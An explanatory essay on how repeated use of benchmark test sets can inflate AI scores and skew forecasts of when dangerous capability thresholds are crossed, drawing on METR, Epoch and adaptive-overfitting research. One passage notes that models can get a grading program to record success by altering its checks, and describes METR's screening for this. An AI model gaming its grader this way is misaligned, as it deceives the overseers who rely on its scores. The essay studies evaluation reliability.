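# Does repeated use of AI benchmarks bias forecasts of when dangerous capabilities arrive?

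## How a benchmark score becomes a predicted date

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that people use to measure and compare AI models. The questions that count towards the score are the benchmark's test set. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their scores. Developers look at these scores when they choose between versions of a model. Forecasters draw a line through past scores and extend it to predict when AI will be able to do things that could cause serious harm.

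A developer who repeatedly checks models against the same test set, and adjusts the next model in response, can raise scores faster than the ability they are meant to measure. A trend line through those scores would then usually reach the dangerous level too soon. If the predicted date is too early, companies and governments put money and attention into safeguards that nobody needs yet, and people take their next warning less seriously once the date passes without incident. If it is too late, the ability arrives before the safeguards are finished. A forecaster who overcorrects for suspected inflation can end up with a date that is too late, so the size of the inflation matters as well as its existence.

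### Capability thresholds

These forecasts usually try to predict when some model will first reach a capability threshold, which is called the crossing date. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or government has said that stronger safeguards are needed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind intends to use such thresholds. The company defines the level at which misuse could occur, maps it to "some concrete, measurable score" on a suite of tests, and times its preparations by forecasts of when models will reach that level.

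Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) describes this threshold as the point where AI doubles the company's pace of progress.

Some proposed thresholds are defined by an amount of work. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest that planners should revise any assumption of slow progress once AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own. The best-known forecasts use a similar scale.

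### The forecasting chain

METR, a research non-profit, measures AI models by their time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4's horizon as about 4 minutes. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unattended, as METR (2026) stresses in a note on the measure's limits. Models usually take much less time than people to finish the tasks they can do.

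The first step is to run models on tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. A much longer one, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. Professionals were timed on most of the tasks, in over 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The researchers used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length, but had to estimate the length of 21 tasks. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and every run counted as a success or a failure.

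The next step is to put the results on a scale where progress looks roughly straight. Percentages are awkward for this, because they stop at 100 and a straight line does not. With a single benchmark, a forecaster can take the logit of the score, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, which turns 50, 73 and 88 per cent into 0, 1 and 2. METR gets its scale from human time instead. For each model it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 on very short tasks to near 0 on very long ones:

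p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h and β are fitted to the model's record. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is one half for any value of β, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) multiplies h by (1/4)^(1/β) to get the 80% horizon.

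Kwa and colleagues measured a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that 80% horizons are roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. That ratio implies a β of about 0.86. A model with this β and o3's 50% horizon would succeed on about 85% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of 110-minute tasks, and about 22% of tasks that take a full working day.

The 50% point depends on the whole curve, so results on tasks much shorter or longer than that point can move it. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of METR's chart, gives an example. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every two-to-four-hour task, which lowered the curve. There are few tasks at these lengths, so a handful of results can change the estimate substantially.

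The scale is not quite even, either. When Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, they found that task difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, though it rose steadily elsewhere. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

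Forecasters then drop most models and keep those that scored at or near the record when they were released. This makes sense because they want to predict when the first model will cross a threshold, not the average one. However, a model whose score was raised by luck on the particular tasks is more likely to set a record and therefore to stay in the data.

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line through the remaining points by regressing the logarithm of the time horizon on release date. The slope gave a doubling time (the time in which the longest horizon of any model doubles) of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. METR fitted the curves for the individual models without using release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the steady growth came from the data and was not built into the method. METR did choose to fit a straight line, however, which on a logarithmic scale means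 exponential growth. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that an exponential trend fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a linear or a hyperbolic one. A later reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, disputes that the data can settle the shape of the trend.

Kwa and colleagues set the threshold at one month of human work, or 167 hours. They chose a month because an AI able to do that much work could write large applications or make new scientific discoveries, and because a new employee takes about that long to become useful. They could not rule out that such a system would be capable of catastrophic harm. Choosing the threshold depends much more on judgement than the other steps do. Nobody has measured how dangerous a model with a 167-hour horizon on software tasks would be, and refining the curve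 or the line would not provide that measurement.

What remains is arithmetic:

crossing date = starting date + doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ starting horizon)

Going from o3's 110 minutes to 167 hours, or one month of work, is a factor of 91, which is about 6.5 doublings. At 207 days each, they take 3.7 years. Counting from April 2025, when METR published its result for o3, the projection reaches one month in late December 2028. The central estimate of Kwa and colleagues was later, in mid-2029, because they used the long-run trend line and o3 lay above it. They gave an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030, though the introduction to the same paper gives mid-2031 as the late end. If the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued, their estimate moved to 2027 or even late 2026. They attributed most of their uncertainty to future changes in the trend and to whether the tasks resemble real work,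 neither of which the interval accounts for.

A forecaster can also pick a date and use the trend line to predict the horizon. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, did this in January 2026. The best measured model then had a horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra guessed 24 because recent progress seemed faster.

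The procedure is weakest at the top of the scale, where the thresholds are. METR warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and a month of work is ten times that. Only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in the set METR introduced in January 2026 had measured human times (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over twenty. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The trend's slope is more reliable than the individual points because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' estimates together. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026)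 found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tried.

### Epoch's capability index

The main alternative to the time horizon is a capability index, a single number for each model estimated from its scores on many benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain its method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They gathered 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and assumed that the score of model m on benchmark b follows a logistic curve, σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)). C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They chose the values that best fit all the scores at once. Because benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, two models can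 be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they fixed it using one old benchmark, WinoGrande. Like METR, they then kept the models that were the best at release, fitted a trend, and extended it. The trend rose by 0.55 units a year, and they extended it three years ahead. The index closely tracks the logarithm of METR's time horizon (R² of 0.85), but inflated scores on the many public benchmarks it includes can affect the capability estimates.

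### Four ways a score can outrun ability

Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of a model, scores them all on the same test set, and builds the next generation from the best one. Part of the winner's lead is skill and part is luck with those particular questions. Adaptive reuse is the repeated use of one test set while choosing later models based on earlier scores on it. Adaptive overfitting is the part of a score that comes from adaptive reuse and would vanish on new questions of the same kind. Keeping the questions secret gives only partial protection against adaptive overfitting, because a developer can choose models using the scores alone. METR sets up its own software around each model on a small set of development tasks and then runs a separate, larger test set, which keeps METR from tuning to the test. But it publishes the results, so developers can still use them to choose later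 models.

Test-targeted training means training on material made to resemble a benchmark, without its actual questions. A company might generate thousands of short, automatically marked programming tasks in the style of a popular test. The model may really get better at such tasks, but a forecaster would be mistaken to take the score as a sign of wider ability. Such training is hard to identify from outside the company. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, and worse on a test with images. They read this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more heavily for code. The result is equally consistent with training aimed at the test and with a decision to make the models good at programming.

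Leakage occurs when a benchmark's questions, answers or hidden grading rules enter the training data. It can happen by accident, when someone posts a test online and a developer later collects that page for training. Sarma and colleagues note documented cases across widely used benchmarks. METR guards against leakage by running its private tasks only through providers that keep no copy of the data.

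A model can also get the grading program to record a success without doing the task, for example by altering the program's checks. METR looks for this in its runs using language models, keyword searches and human readers, and reviewers correct the scores of the runs they catch.

Strictly speaking, only adaptive overfitting results from adaptive reuse. Like adaptive overfitting, test-targeted training and leakage tend to increase the longer a benchmark has been in circulation and the more developers care about it. Exploiting the grader depends more on how well the scoring is protected, and can happen on a benchmark's first day.

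A fresh test, the usual remedy for inflated benchmark scores, removes only some of the inflation. It consists of new questions, written the same way as the old ones, that no developer has seen or received scores on. Gains from adaptive overfitting should disappear, and so should most gains from leaked questions and answers. Much of the gain from test-targeted training will remain, because the new questions are of the kind the model trained for, and a faulty grader carried over from the old test can still be exploited in the same ways. A drop in scores on a fresh test can therefore overstate the effect of adaptive reuse, because it also includes the effect of leakage. Even if the score doesn't change, the ability may not extend beyond that kind of test.

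A benchmark can also be a poor guide to real work before anyone has reused it. Naam compared time horizons estimated from Epoch's index with those OpenAI reported for its internal research tasks, and the estimates were 33 times longer at 80% success. Inflated scores may account for some of that gap, but real work is also messier than tasks a program can grade, and a new benchmark built the same way would be no messier than the old one.

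## How repeated testing on the same questions inflates scores

A test set is a sample of the many questions its makers could have written by the same recipe. A model's true score is the share of all those possible questions that it would get right. The measured score differs from the true score partly by chance, and adaptive reuse, in which developers use past scores to guide changes to their models, can turn that random error into a consistent upward bias. The size of the bias depends much more on how developers use their scores than on how many models they test.

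### Models chosen without sight of the test

Suppose a developer settles on every model before seeing any scores. For one model and a test of n questions, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the measured score misses the true score by more than ε:

P(|measured − true| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²n)

With k models, the chance that at least one score misses by that much is no greater than the sum of the separate chances. This step, the union bound, multiplies the right-hand side by k:

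P(at least one score misses by more than ε) ≤ 2k exp(−2ε²n)

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n)

On a test of 1,000 questions, a single score is then within 4.3 percentage points of its true value. If the developer tests 1,000 models, all 1,000 scores are within about 7.3 points. For a million models, the margin is 9.4 points. The margin grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of models, so one test can be used on very many models as long as nobody uses the scores to design the next model.

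The bound also covers the top-scoring model, because it holds for every model at once. Picking the top scorer once inflates the score only slightly. If a developer trained twenty versions of a model, all with a true score of 50% and independent errors, and kept the best, it would score about 53% on average. The best of 1,000 such models would score about 55%.

### Letting scores guide the next model

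Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the model was chosen independently of the particular questions in the test. A model built using earlier scores breaks that assumption, because those scores contain information about the questions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that can greatly inflate a score without any knowledge of the subject or access to the questions.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with two options each. A developer fills in 100 answer sheets by tossing a coin for every question, then submits them all. Most score within two or three points of 50%. Whenever a sheet scores below 50%, the developer reverses every answer on it, so a score of 49% becomes 51%. The developer then makes a final sheet using the most common answer to each question across the 100 sheets.

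The final sheet scores about 60% with 100 random sheets and about 79% with 1,000. Its true score is 50% in both cases because it contains only coin tosses, and it would score about that on a fresh test.

A random sheet's score on n questions differs from one half by 1/√(2πn) on average, which is 1.26 percentage points when n is 1,000. After the reversals, each sheet has about a 51.26% chance of being right on any given question. Among 100 sheets, the right answer therefore gets 51.26 votes on average, 1.26 more than an even split. The vote count has a standard deviation of about 5 across questions, so this lead is about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the right answer wins the vote on about 60% of the questions.

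For k sheets, the average lead is k/√(2πn) votes and the standard deviation is √k/2. Dividing one by the other gives √(2k/πn), so the final score is roughly

Φ(√(2k/πn)) ≈ 1/2 + (1/π)√(k/n)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the approximation on the right holds while k is well below n. Each sheet contributes a faint clue of size 1/√n. The clues add up in proportion to k while the noise grows only as √k, which leaves a gain proportional to √(k/n).

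If the developer had fixed every model in advance, the union bound would have kept all scores within 6.4 points of the truth for 101 models and within 7.3 points for 1,001. Instead, the final sheet's score is inflated by about 3 points after 10 sheets, 10 points after 100 and 29 points after 1,000. Only the final sheet depends on any earlier score, so a single adaptive step is enough to cause this inflation. A plot of those final scores would appear to show steady progress, even though the developer had learned nothing about the subject.

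Blum and Hardt's own version of the attack discards the low-scoring sheets instead of reversing them, which would give about 57% in the 100-sheet example. They prove that the gain still grows as √(k/n). Rounding published scores to whole percentages would not stop the attack, because it works as long as each score is accurate to within 1/√n, or about 3 percentage points on a test of 1,000 questions.

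*Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a machine learning textbook (Hardt and Recht, 2021), shows that a cleverer developer could not inflate scores much more than the majority vote does. A score on n questions can take only n + 1 values, so a developer who responds to scores in a fixed way can follow at most (n + 1)^k different paths through k rounds of testing. The possible paths do not depend on which questions are in the test, so the union bound applies to every model on every path. It gives an error of order √(k log(n + 1)/n), which exceeds the majority vote's gain only by a logarithmic factor. The bound is nearly useless as a numerical guarantee, because it allows an error of 59 points for 100 scores on 1,000 questions.

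A larger test reduces this inflation. On 10,000 questions, the same 100 sheets would gain 3 points instead of 10. METR's original set has only 170 tasks, but they are not two-choice questions, and not everyone can submit guesses. On a two-choice test of that size that was open to anyone, 17 sheets would gain the full 10 points.

Scores are also harder to inflate when each question has more possible answers. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that with m options per question, an attacker who starts with no knowledge needs at least about m times as many submissions to get the same inflation, as long as k is small compared with n/m. They then tried to inflate scores on ImageNet, which has 50,000 test images and 1,000 possible labels, starting from a model that already got about 75% right. Their best attack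 used only the model's top two guesses for each image, which reduced the problem to two options. It gained about 3 points with 5,000 submissions, whereas the coin-toss formula gives 10 points for the same ratio of submissions to questions.

Feldman and colleagues think a well-meaning developer is unlikely to carry out such an attack by accident, because of the sophistication it requires. Many tests that matter for forecasting require a working program or an open-ended answer, so random guesses score close to zero. On these tests, an attacker would have to start with existing models' answers and mix them.

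### Releasing less information

A test's organisers can also slow the inflation by controlling what each score reveals. Two groups published methods for this in 2015.

A holdout is data that a developer keeps back from training in order to check the finished model. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a holdout that developers can consult many times. A program called Thresholdout stands between the developer and the data, and handles each model in the following way:

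1. It computes the model's score on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as one point, it returns the training score. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

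The program also adds noise to the threshold, because even the choice between steps 2 and 3 reveals something about the holdout. The noise is large enough that replacing any one holdout item would hardly change the probability of any given answer. This property is called differential privacy, and it came from research on protecting personal records. It helps here because a developer who can't detect the influence of single items can't tailor a model to them. A series of differentially private answers is still private, though less so, even when each request depends on earlier answers.

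Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, all the answers stay accurate until the budget runs out. The required holdout size grows only with the logarithm of the total number of requests, but roughly with the square root of the budget. Only catching a model that overfits uses up the budget, so checking one that does not overfit requires very little additional holdout data.

The researchers tested Thresholdout on pure noise. The data had 10,000 variables, none of them related to the label, with 10,000 examples for training and 10,000 in the holdout. The analyst kept variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the best 500. An ordinary holdout put its accuracy at over 63%, although no classifier could truly beat 50%. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting, but its accuracy estimates could still be off by up to four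 percentage points because of the threshold the researchers had chosen. It also needs training data from the same source as the test data, which a benchmark with only a test set lacks.

According to *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015), the number of times people can use a holdout grows roughly as the square of its size. In a holdout of n questions, one question can change a score by at most 1/n. The information that leaks from k noisy scores accumulates roughly as √k, so noise of order √k/n on each score is enough to hide the effect of any single question. Keeping that noise small requires n to grow as √k. According to *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020), answering k adaptive requests to within an error of α requires about √k/α² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

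No method can do substantially better in general. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) proves that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no practical algorithm can accurately answer more than about n² adaptive requests from n samples. When the data have enough dimensions, the limit holds even for an algorithm with unlimited computing power. The proof adapts the codes that film companies use to trace pirated copies. An analyst who knows the source of the data makes requests that work like watermarks, and the answers gradually reveal which items are in the sample. The analyst then asks about a property that those items share and the rest of the population lacks.

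This √k requirement is much lower than the requirement for publishing raw scores, but it is still high for a test of ordinary size. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with a tolerance of 5 points, a test of 1,000 questions allows about six adaptive scores, and a test of 10,000 allows about 600.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt avoid the √k growth in error by accurately estimating only the best score so far, which they point out is all a leaderboard needs. Their method, the Ladder, compares each new model with the current record. If the new model beats the record by more than a set step, the Ladder publishes its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the old record, and the developer learns only that the model was not a clear improvement.

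Scores run from 0 to 100%, so with a step of two points the Ladder's record can change at most 50 times, which tightly limits how much the leaderboard can reveal. An exact score on 1,000 questions carries about 10 bits of information, so 1,000 exact scores carry nearly 10,000 bits. A list of the rounds in which the Ladder's record changed, with the new values, takes about 920 bits for 1,000 submissions and about 1,430 for a million. Because there are fewer possible histories, the union bound has fewer models to cover, and the error of the published record is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n questions.

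The error now depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm, but it shrinks more slowly as the test size n grows, in proportion to n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2). Hardt used randomness to improve this rate to n^(−0.4) in *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017).

The table shows how many questions each approach needs to keep the error fixed, leaving out constants and minor factors.

| How the developer gets scores | Questions needed | If k rises from 100 to 10,000 |
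|---|---|---|
| Every score, all models fixed in advance | log k | about 2 times as many |
| Every exact score, adaptive choices | k | about 100 times as many |
| Every score with noise, adaptive choices | √k | about 10 times as many |
| Clear new records only, adaptive choices | log k | about 2 times as many |

Choosing a good step in advance is hard, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step automatically. It publishes a new score when the improvement is larger than one standard error of the difference between the new model and the previous best. In a simulated attack on 4,000 questions, exact scores became strongly inflated, while the Ladder's record stayed within the range expected from luck alone. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. The Ladder's ranking was almost the same as the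 contest's original ranking, which had shown little overfitting.

The Ladder protects the accuracy of the best score so far, which is all that forecasters need if they keep only record-setting models. It also suggests why inflation might be mild on leaderboards that don't use it. Blum and Hardt argue that developers are in effect running the Ladder themselves if they consult a test only to see whether their latest model scores well above the previous best. This explanation fits *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019), which found little sign of substantial overfitting in over a hundred Kaggle competitions.

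### Many scores, many winners

The argument assumes that there is only one record to beat. Developers of language models usually see separate scores for coding, mathematics, translation and so on, and a model that is mediocre overall may lead on some mixture of them. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) studied how this affects the Ladder's protection.

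In their setting, a benchmark has d criteria, such as error rates on d tasks. Users can weight the criteria however they like. After each submission, someone requests a weighting, and the leaderboard has to report the best weighted score so far. Both the next model and the next weighting can depend on everything the leaderboard has already published. Allouah and Duchi prove how many questions are needed, in the worst case, to keep all k reports accurate at a fixed tolerance:

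- about log k, for any fixed number of criteria
- about √k, once the number of criteria reaches a constant times log k

Between these two cases, the requirement grows exponentially with the number of criteria. A benchmark with few criteria and many submissions can therefore keep most of the Ladder's advantage, but surprisingly few extra criteria are enough to lose it. Log k only doubles when the number of submissions rises from a thousand to a million. The theorem does not give a usable value for the constant, so organisers can't use it to work out whether five or ten criteria are too many for their benchmark.

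The result depends on what Allouah and Duchi call frontier capacity, the length of the longest sequence of models in which each new model beats all the earlier ones by a fixed margin under some permitted weighting of the criteria. In one of their examples, which has two criteria, model A has error rates of 10% and 90%, model B has 40% on both, and model C has 90% and 10%. With equal weights, B beats A because it averages 40% and A averages 50%. If only the second criterion counts, C then beats B by 30 points. Each model has been the best at some point, but C would never have set a record on an equal-weight leaderboard because it also averages 50%.

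With a single criterion and a margin of 10 points, such a sequence can contain at most 11 models, because the error rate can fall by 10 points only ten times. If users can look at ten criteria but only one at a time, the limit is 101. If they can mix the criteria freely, the possible length grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

Capacity matters because each new leader's published score reveals something new about the hidden questions. The proof constructs a long sequence of models, each certain to lead under its own weighting. It then encodes an arbitrary request for information as a small adjustment to each model's score. The adjustment is too small to change which model leads, so the model still sets a record and its published score includes the adjustment. A leaderboard meant to report only records therefore reveals the answer to every request, and the error again grows with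 √k.

An attacker can still work out an unknown quantity when only the winner's name is published. The attacker submits two models that are identical except that one carries the unknown quantity and the other a known value. The winner's name shows which is larger, and repeating the comparison with different known values narrows the range in which the unknown quantity can lie.

Allouah and Duchi also extend the Ladder to many criteria. Their Frontier Ladder keeps a new set of scores only if it clearly improves on the best so far under at least one weighting. It adds noise to that decision and to the scores it keeps. When the number of criteria is fixed, the method matches their lower limits up to constants and smaller factors. In the high-dimensional case, a standard noise-based method achieves the √k rate.

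### Attacks on four language-model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi attacked archived results from four real benchmarks, because a worst-case theorem might depend on models that nobody would build. Two of the benchmarks came from HELM, a project for standardised evaluation of language models. The others were LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions, and the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the AI company Hugging Face ran for models that anyone can download.

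Their attack resembles the coin-toss sheets. For each benchmark, they picked two existing language models with different strengths and made thousands of "routers", each of which uses a random rule to decide which model answers each question. The choice of model affects a router's score only on questions where the two models score differently, and the researchers could calculate that score from archived results without running either model. They split each benchmark into questions that the attacker could get scores on repeatedly, fresh questions for use at the end, and a small third portion for choosing the two models.

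The attacker received one of two restricted kinds of feedback. With single-score feedback, the attacker saw a router's overall score only if that score set a new record. With task-level feedback, the attacker saw a router's score on every task, unless an earlier submission had scored at least as high on all of them and higher on at least one. At the end, the attacker combined the promising routers by majority vote into one final router, the only submission that depended on the feedback. The attack used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the other benchmarks, and the researchers repeated it 250 times with different splits.

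The score gap is the largest difference, at any point in a run, between the best published score and the best true score, as estimated from the fresh questions. The table gives the 90th percentile, meaning that the gap was no larger than this in nine runs out of ten. A false win is a run in which the final router ranked first among the genuine models on the reused questions but not on the fresh ones.

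| Benchmark | Tasks or criteria | Reused questions | Gap, task-level (points) | Gap, single score (points) | False wins, task-level | False wins, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.36 | 3.86 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.54 | 7.22 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.62 | 2.00 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM | 6 | 1,278 | 11.93 | 3.48 | 100% | 61.2% |
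| Average | | | 8.36 | 4.14 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The gap averaged 8.36 points with task-level feedback and 4.14 with a single score. The final router never ranked first on the fresh questions. On HELM Capabilities, task-level feedback improved its average rank on the reused questions from 3.2 to 1.3, but its average rank on the fresh questions was 5.7 with either kind of feedback, so the extra detail did not improve its real ability.

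The amount of feedback explains most of the contrast. On HELM Lite, the task-level leaderboard revealed results for about 13,000 random routers per run. The single-score leaderboard revealed results for fewer than one per hundred runs, because a random mixture of two models almost never beat the best genuine model overall.

Some of the 8.36 points comes from chance rather than the attack. Scores on small samples vary even when nobody adapts to them, and the LiveBench split had only 204 reused questions, which gives a standard error of up to 3.5 points. The difference between the two kinds of feedback is a cleaner measure, because both attacks used the same routers and splits. That difference was between 2.5 and 3.3 points on three of the benchmarks and 8.5 on Open LLM, which raises the average considerably.

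Requiring clearer improvements helped only partly. When the leaderboard on HELM Capabilities showed results only for improvements of more than half a point, false wins fell to 66.8% with task-level feedback and to 8.4% with a single score. Requiring larger margins reduced false wins further but also began to hide real progress, which made the published records less accurate.

### Whether developers behave like the attack

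In the experiments, task-level feedback was enough to produce large false gains. Allouah and Duchi leave open whether ordinary model development also produces them.

Ordinary development probably inflates scores less than this, because developers don't train 32,768 language models at random and take a vote among them. Hardt and Recht point out that real models are also similar, in that they tend to get the same easy questions right and the same hard ones wrong. A thousand similar models reveal much less about a test than a thousand random answer sheets, because most of their scores repeat what earlier scores showed. Developers also discard most small changes and build on the large improvements, as in the Ladder.

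Other features of current practice make inflation more likely. The Ladder and the reusable holdout work only if the organisers control access to the scores. When a benchmark's questions and answers are public, a developer can score models privately as often as it likes and see the result on every question. That is more information than either kind of feedback in the experiments revealed. Developers also watch many benchmarks at once. Epoch's capability index alone draws on 38, and a model can lead on many different combinations of them. Allouah and Duchi add that the commercial value of a high ranking gives companies a reason to game the tests.

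We can't tell from the theory which of these influences is stronger, because it puts limits on what could happen but gives little information about what usually does. Allouah and Duchi suggest tracing which comparisons developers used to choose their later models, then checking whether the resulting gains also appear on new questions from the same source.

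## What happened when researchers rebuilt old test sets

Researchers can find out how much repeated testing has inflated scores by running old models on fresh tests. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups did this for some of the most heavily reused tests in machine learning. Scores usually fell, sometimes by more than ten points, but adaptive overfitting seems to explain little of the drop.

### New images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

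CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs. A model has to choose the right label from ten options on CIFAR-10 and from 1,000 on ImageNet. Developers had been comparing models on the same test images for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new images for CIFAR-10 (*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, 2018). A broad range of models were 4 to 10 percentage points less accurate on the new images than on the original test images.

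In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) then added ImageNet and tested more models. They took 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images from the larger collection that CIFAR-10's makers had used. They took 10,000 new ImageNet images from the photo site Flickr, all uploaded at about the same time as the originals. They followed the original labelling process and, for ImageNet, had at least ten paid online workers judge whether each image matched its label.

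Every model did worse on the new images. The drops were 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues split each drop into three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − true score on old-style images) + (true score on old-style images − true score on new-style images) + (true score on new-style images − new score)

A drop in accuracy on a rebuilt test set can come from adaptive overfitting to the old test, a difference in difficulty between the two tests, or luck in drawing the new images. Luck accounts for only about one percentage point on a test of 10,000 images, so the large drops must come mostly from overfitting or difficulty.

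Researchers can separate those two causes by comparing scores from many models, but not from a single model's scores. Developers of later models had more previous scores to learn from. If adaptive overfitting caused the drops, later models' scores should therefore fall more than earlier models' scores, and recent progress should look smaller on the new images than on the original ones.

Models that scored higher on the old tests generally lost less accuracy on the new ones. The best CIFAR-10 model lost 2.9 percentage points, while a method from before the deep learning era lost 12.5. On average, each point that models had gained on the old test corresponded to 1.69 points on the new CIFAR-10 test (95% interval 1.63 to 1.76) and 1.11 points on the new ImageNet test (1.07 to 1.19). The ranking of the models barely changed.

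Harder images are therefore a more likely cause, and Recht and colleagues showed how easily they could arise. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, varying only how many workers had to agree that an image matched its label. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version designed to match ImageNet, 3.2 points lower on the version that required at least 70% of workers to agree, and 2.1 points higher on the version with the highest agreement.

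Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in how the new images were matched to ImageNet's. With only about ten workers per image, agreement is a noisy measure of how clear an image is. ImageNet's makers had already removed most unclear images, but the new Flickr pool still contained many. An unclear image from that pool could reach 80% agreement by luck and be matched with an ImageNet image that really was that clear. This made the new test harder, even though the agreement figures looked alike.

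Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers. Average agreement was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained, give or take 1.5. Adaptive overfitting could account for some of the remainder, and so could other small differences between the tests.

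Recht and colleagues acknowledge that comparing earlier and later models would miss an effect of reuse that raised every model's score by the same amount, because later models would then lose no more on the rebuilt test than earlier ones. Detecting a uniform effect requires new questions from exactly the same source as the old ones.

### Recovered digits and hidden Kaggle scores

MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from 1994, comes close to meeting that requirement. Its makers prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the rest were lost. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed the missing 50,000 from the original government archive. The original image processing was undocumented, so they adjusted their own version until its output matched the known training digits almost pixel for pixel.

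Most error rates were slightly higher on the recovered digits. A classic neural network's rose from 0.82% to 1.08%, and the best model's rose from 0.24% to 0.32%. These are small changes after 25 years of use, although the best model's errors rose by a third. The ranking was almost the same, and the best model stayed first. The two sets don't match perfectly, because 48 people wrote nearly half of the 10,000 released digits.

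Yadav and Bottou also explain why rankings hold up better than scores. Suppose model A gets 200 of 10,000 digits wrong and model B gets 170 wrong. They disagree on 50 digits, of which B gets 40 right and A gets 10. An unusually easy set of digits would help both models, so the comparison depends only on these 50. The conclusion that B is better holds at 95% confidence even if this is one of 4,545 such comparisons. When each error rate is estimated separately, the uncertainty in A's is too wide to distinguish it from B's after only 50 experiments. The slope of a trend line benefits in the same way, because it depends on differences between scores.

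Kaggle competitions allow an even cleaner comparison because Kaggle randomly splits each test into a public part, which determines the leaderboard during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner. Contestants submit answers to all the questions without knowing which are public. The two parts should be equally difficult, so a gap between the scores suggests adaptive overfitting or chance.

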